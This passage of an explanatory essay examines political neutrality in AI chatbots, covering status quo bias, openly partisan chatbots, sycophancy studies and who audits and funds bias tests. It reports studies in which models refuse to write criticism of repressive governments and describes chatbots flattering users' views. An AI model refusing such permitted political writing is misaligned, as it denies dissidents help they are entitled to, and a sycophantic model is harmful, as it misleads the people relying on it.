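A chatbot that takes no side may still help whichever side is already winning, as Fisher and colleagues argue about inaction in general. For instance, if someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot avoids the question by replying that the current share is 30%, it may seem to endorse that figure. Andrew Hall, one of the political scientists who studied how Americans see chatbots' slant, told Harrison that there was "no clean solution" to the problem.

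Hall cites the Fairness Doctrine as a precedent in *AI's Political Architecture*. From 1949 to 1987, the doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said it led networks to avoid those issues because covering one meant giving airtime to everybody with an opinion on it.

Refusals provide the best evidence for the objection. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports a test in which models had to write flyers and poems criticising governments. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) says leading models were twice as likely to refuse when the government was repressive. Such a refusal doesn't help a dissident, even if the rule behind it sounds impartial.

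The objection is weaker against a chatbot that gives reformers' best arguments. A tenant who has never heard of a land value tax might first learn about it from a balanced answer about housing costs. Favoring the status quo is also different from favoring a party, because conservatives who want to abolish a federal department and liberals who want public health insurance both want change.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) explains that John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and considered neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible". A neutral chatbot would help some people's causes more than others, but so would a chatbot that campaigned for reform. Unequal effects therefore do not by themselves show that a company should give up on neutrality. The company can still promise not to try to help either side, and to apply the same rules to both.

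These replies don't fully answer the objection. OpenAI's rule that attention should be proportional to acceptance and evidence puts new ideas at a disadvantage, because they often have little of either. A chatbot that followed this rule in America in 1800 would probably have given the abolition of slavery very little space. Hall advises companies to decide which values are non-negotiable, as OpenAI has done with slavery. That avoids the worst cases, but it gives the company more of the power over political values that a promise of neutrality is supposed to limit.

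### Openly different chatbots

Developers could also give their chatbots different politics from one another and tell users what those politics are. Hall thinks this would lower the stakes, because no single company would seem to be dictating values to everyone and users would feel less coerced. He worries that people would choose a chatbot that shares their values and then hear only what they already believe.

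There is evidence for that worry. When people checking headlines could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, most chose the one that shared their political leaning. Outside politics, Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) as evidence that people prefer sycophantic AI to systems that push back.

Hall's data are more encouraging, since people of all parties preferred answers that seemed unslanted. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that sycophantic chatbots must drive people apart. The ordinary chatbot in that experiment was measurably sycophantic, but after people used it, their choices became more alike on average, and more accurate where there was a correct answer. A more sycophantic version weakened this convergence without reversing it. The paper found little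 sign that users' choice of chatbot would make sycophancy more harmful, but it warns that politics may be different.

Users who choose a partisan chatbot may not always get the politics they expect. Brookings found that Arya, the model from the conservative social network Gab, landed at the far right of Pew's quiz, but it changed its answer between attempts on 42.5% of questions and sometimes scrambled the words of the options. In *The Washington Post*'s test, half of the answers from Gab's chatbot gave only a left-leaning position.

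Brookings opposes building rival partisan chatbots because it expects them to deepen polarisation. Its results suggest a more immediate objection, which is that telling users about a chatbot's slant is useful only if the description is accurate. Checking the description takes the same kind of outside testing as checking a claim of neutrality.

### Who audits the chatbots, and who pays?

By late 2026, several outside groups had tested chatbots' political behaviour. One, a think tank at Vanderbilt University called The Future of Free Speech, ranks models by how well they protect free expression. The table shows who runs or funds some of these tests.

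| Outside test | What it examines | Who runs or funds it |
|---|---|---|
| CITP | Effect of memory on ChatGPT's election answers | Princeton University |
| Brookings | Answers to political quizzes | A think tank with a range of donors |
| Novaknown (NewsGuard's audit) | Partisan websites among chatbots' sources | NewsGuard, which sells reliability labels |
| Bloomberg Government (Forum AI's study) | Accuracy, bias and sources in answers about the news | Forum AI |
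| Oversight Board | Refusals to criticise governments | A body funded by Meta |
| The Future of Free Speech | Protection of free expression | Rising Tide Foundation and Swedish Postcode Lottery Foundation |

Meta makes its own models, so it has a stake in the Oversight Board's results. Individual researchers can also have ties to companies. Hall, for example, discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and to the investment firm a16z crypto, on unrelated matters.

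Besides publishing its test, Anthropic announced a review in April 2026 with The Future of Free Speech and two other outside groups. The review covers how Anthropic's models handle free expression, including political conversations, but it does not seem to have produced a public report yet.

*AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, has already criticized the reviewers for taking money from the left. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which the article presented as the balance on the right, had received $1.7 million from the Packard Foundation and $976,000 from Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is a major Democratic donor. The innovation foundation says it has funders on both sides. A donor's politics don't show that a review is biased, but the article shows that hiring outside reviewers can shift the argument about neutrality from the company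 to the reviewers.

A second weakness is that most audits happen only once. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that chatbots change often and that researchers usually can't recover the answers voters got last month. They want systems that ask many models the same wide range of questions every day or week and store the answers. This would reveal changes that companies had not announced. They concede that it would be costly and complex, especially across many languages and countries.

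Small audits are cheap but imprecise. The Stochastic Parrot used 36 opposing pairs of prompts and a judge from another company to test two of the Claude models that Anthropic had scored at 99%. The models passed on 34 to 36 pairs. Even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so a test of that size can't confirm or refute the 99%.

No major developer seems to have accepted an external standard for political neutrality. Brookings knew of no shared industry benchmark. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias and that it would like to help create a common standard, but so far it has offered other companies its own test. The closest thing to an outside requirement is the federal purchasing rule M-26-04, under which vendors evaluate themselves.

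In May 2026, the Office of Rep. Lawler's *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (2026) asked companies whether they had done any "internal or third-party audit". A company that had only run its own test could truthfully answer yes. In July, the FTC requested comments on a proposed policy statement about AI answers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) replied that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. If courts agree, the government will have little room to impose a neutrality standard on chatbots it does not buy.

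Hall proposes that outside organisations certify methods and check companies' claims, without telling companies how to resolve disputed questions. He also wants ordinary Americans to judge slant, because models' judgments often differed from theirs in his research. He admits that surveying people is too expensive to do regularly and that answers they consider neutral may be factually wrong, so a panel of readers would also need fact-checkers. To address complaints like The Daily Signal's, auditing groups could work in pairs, one funded from the left and one from the right, and agree on the questions and scoring before either sees an answer.
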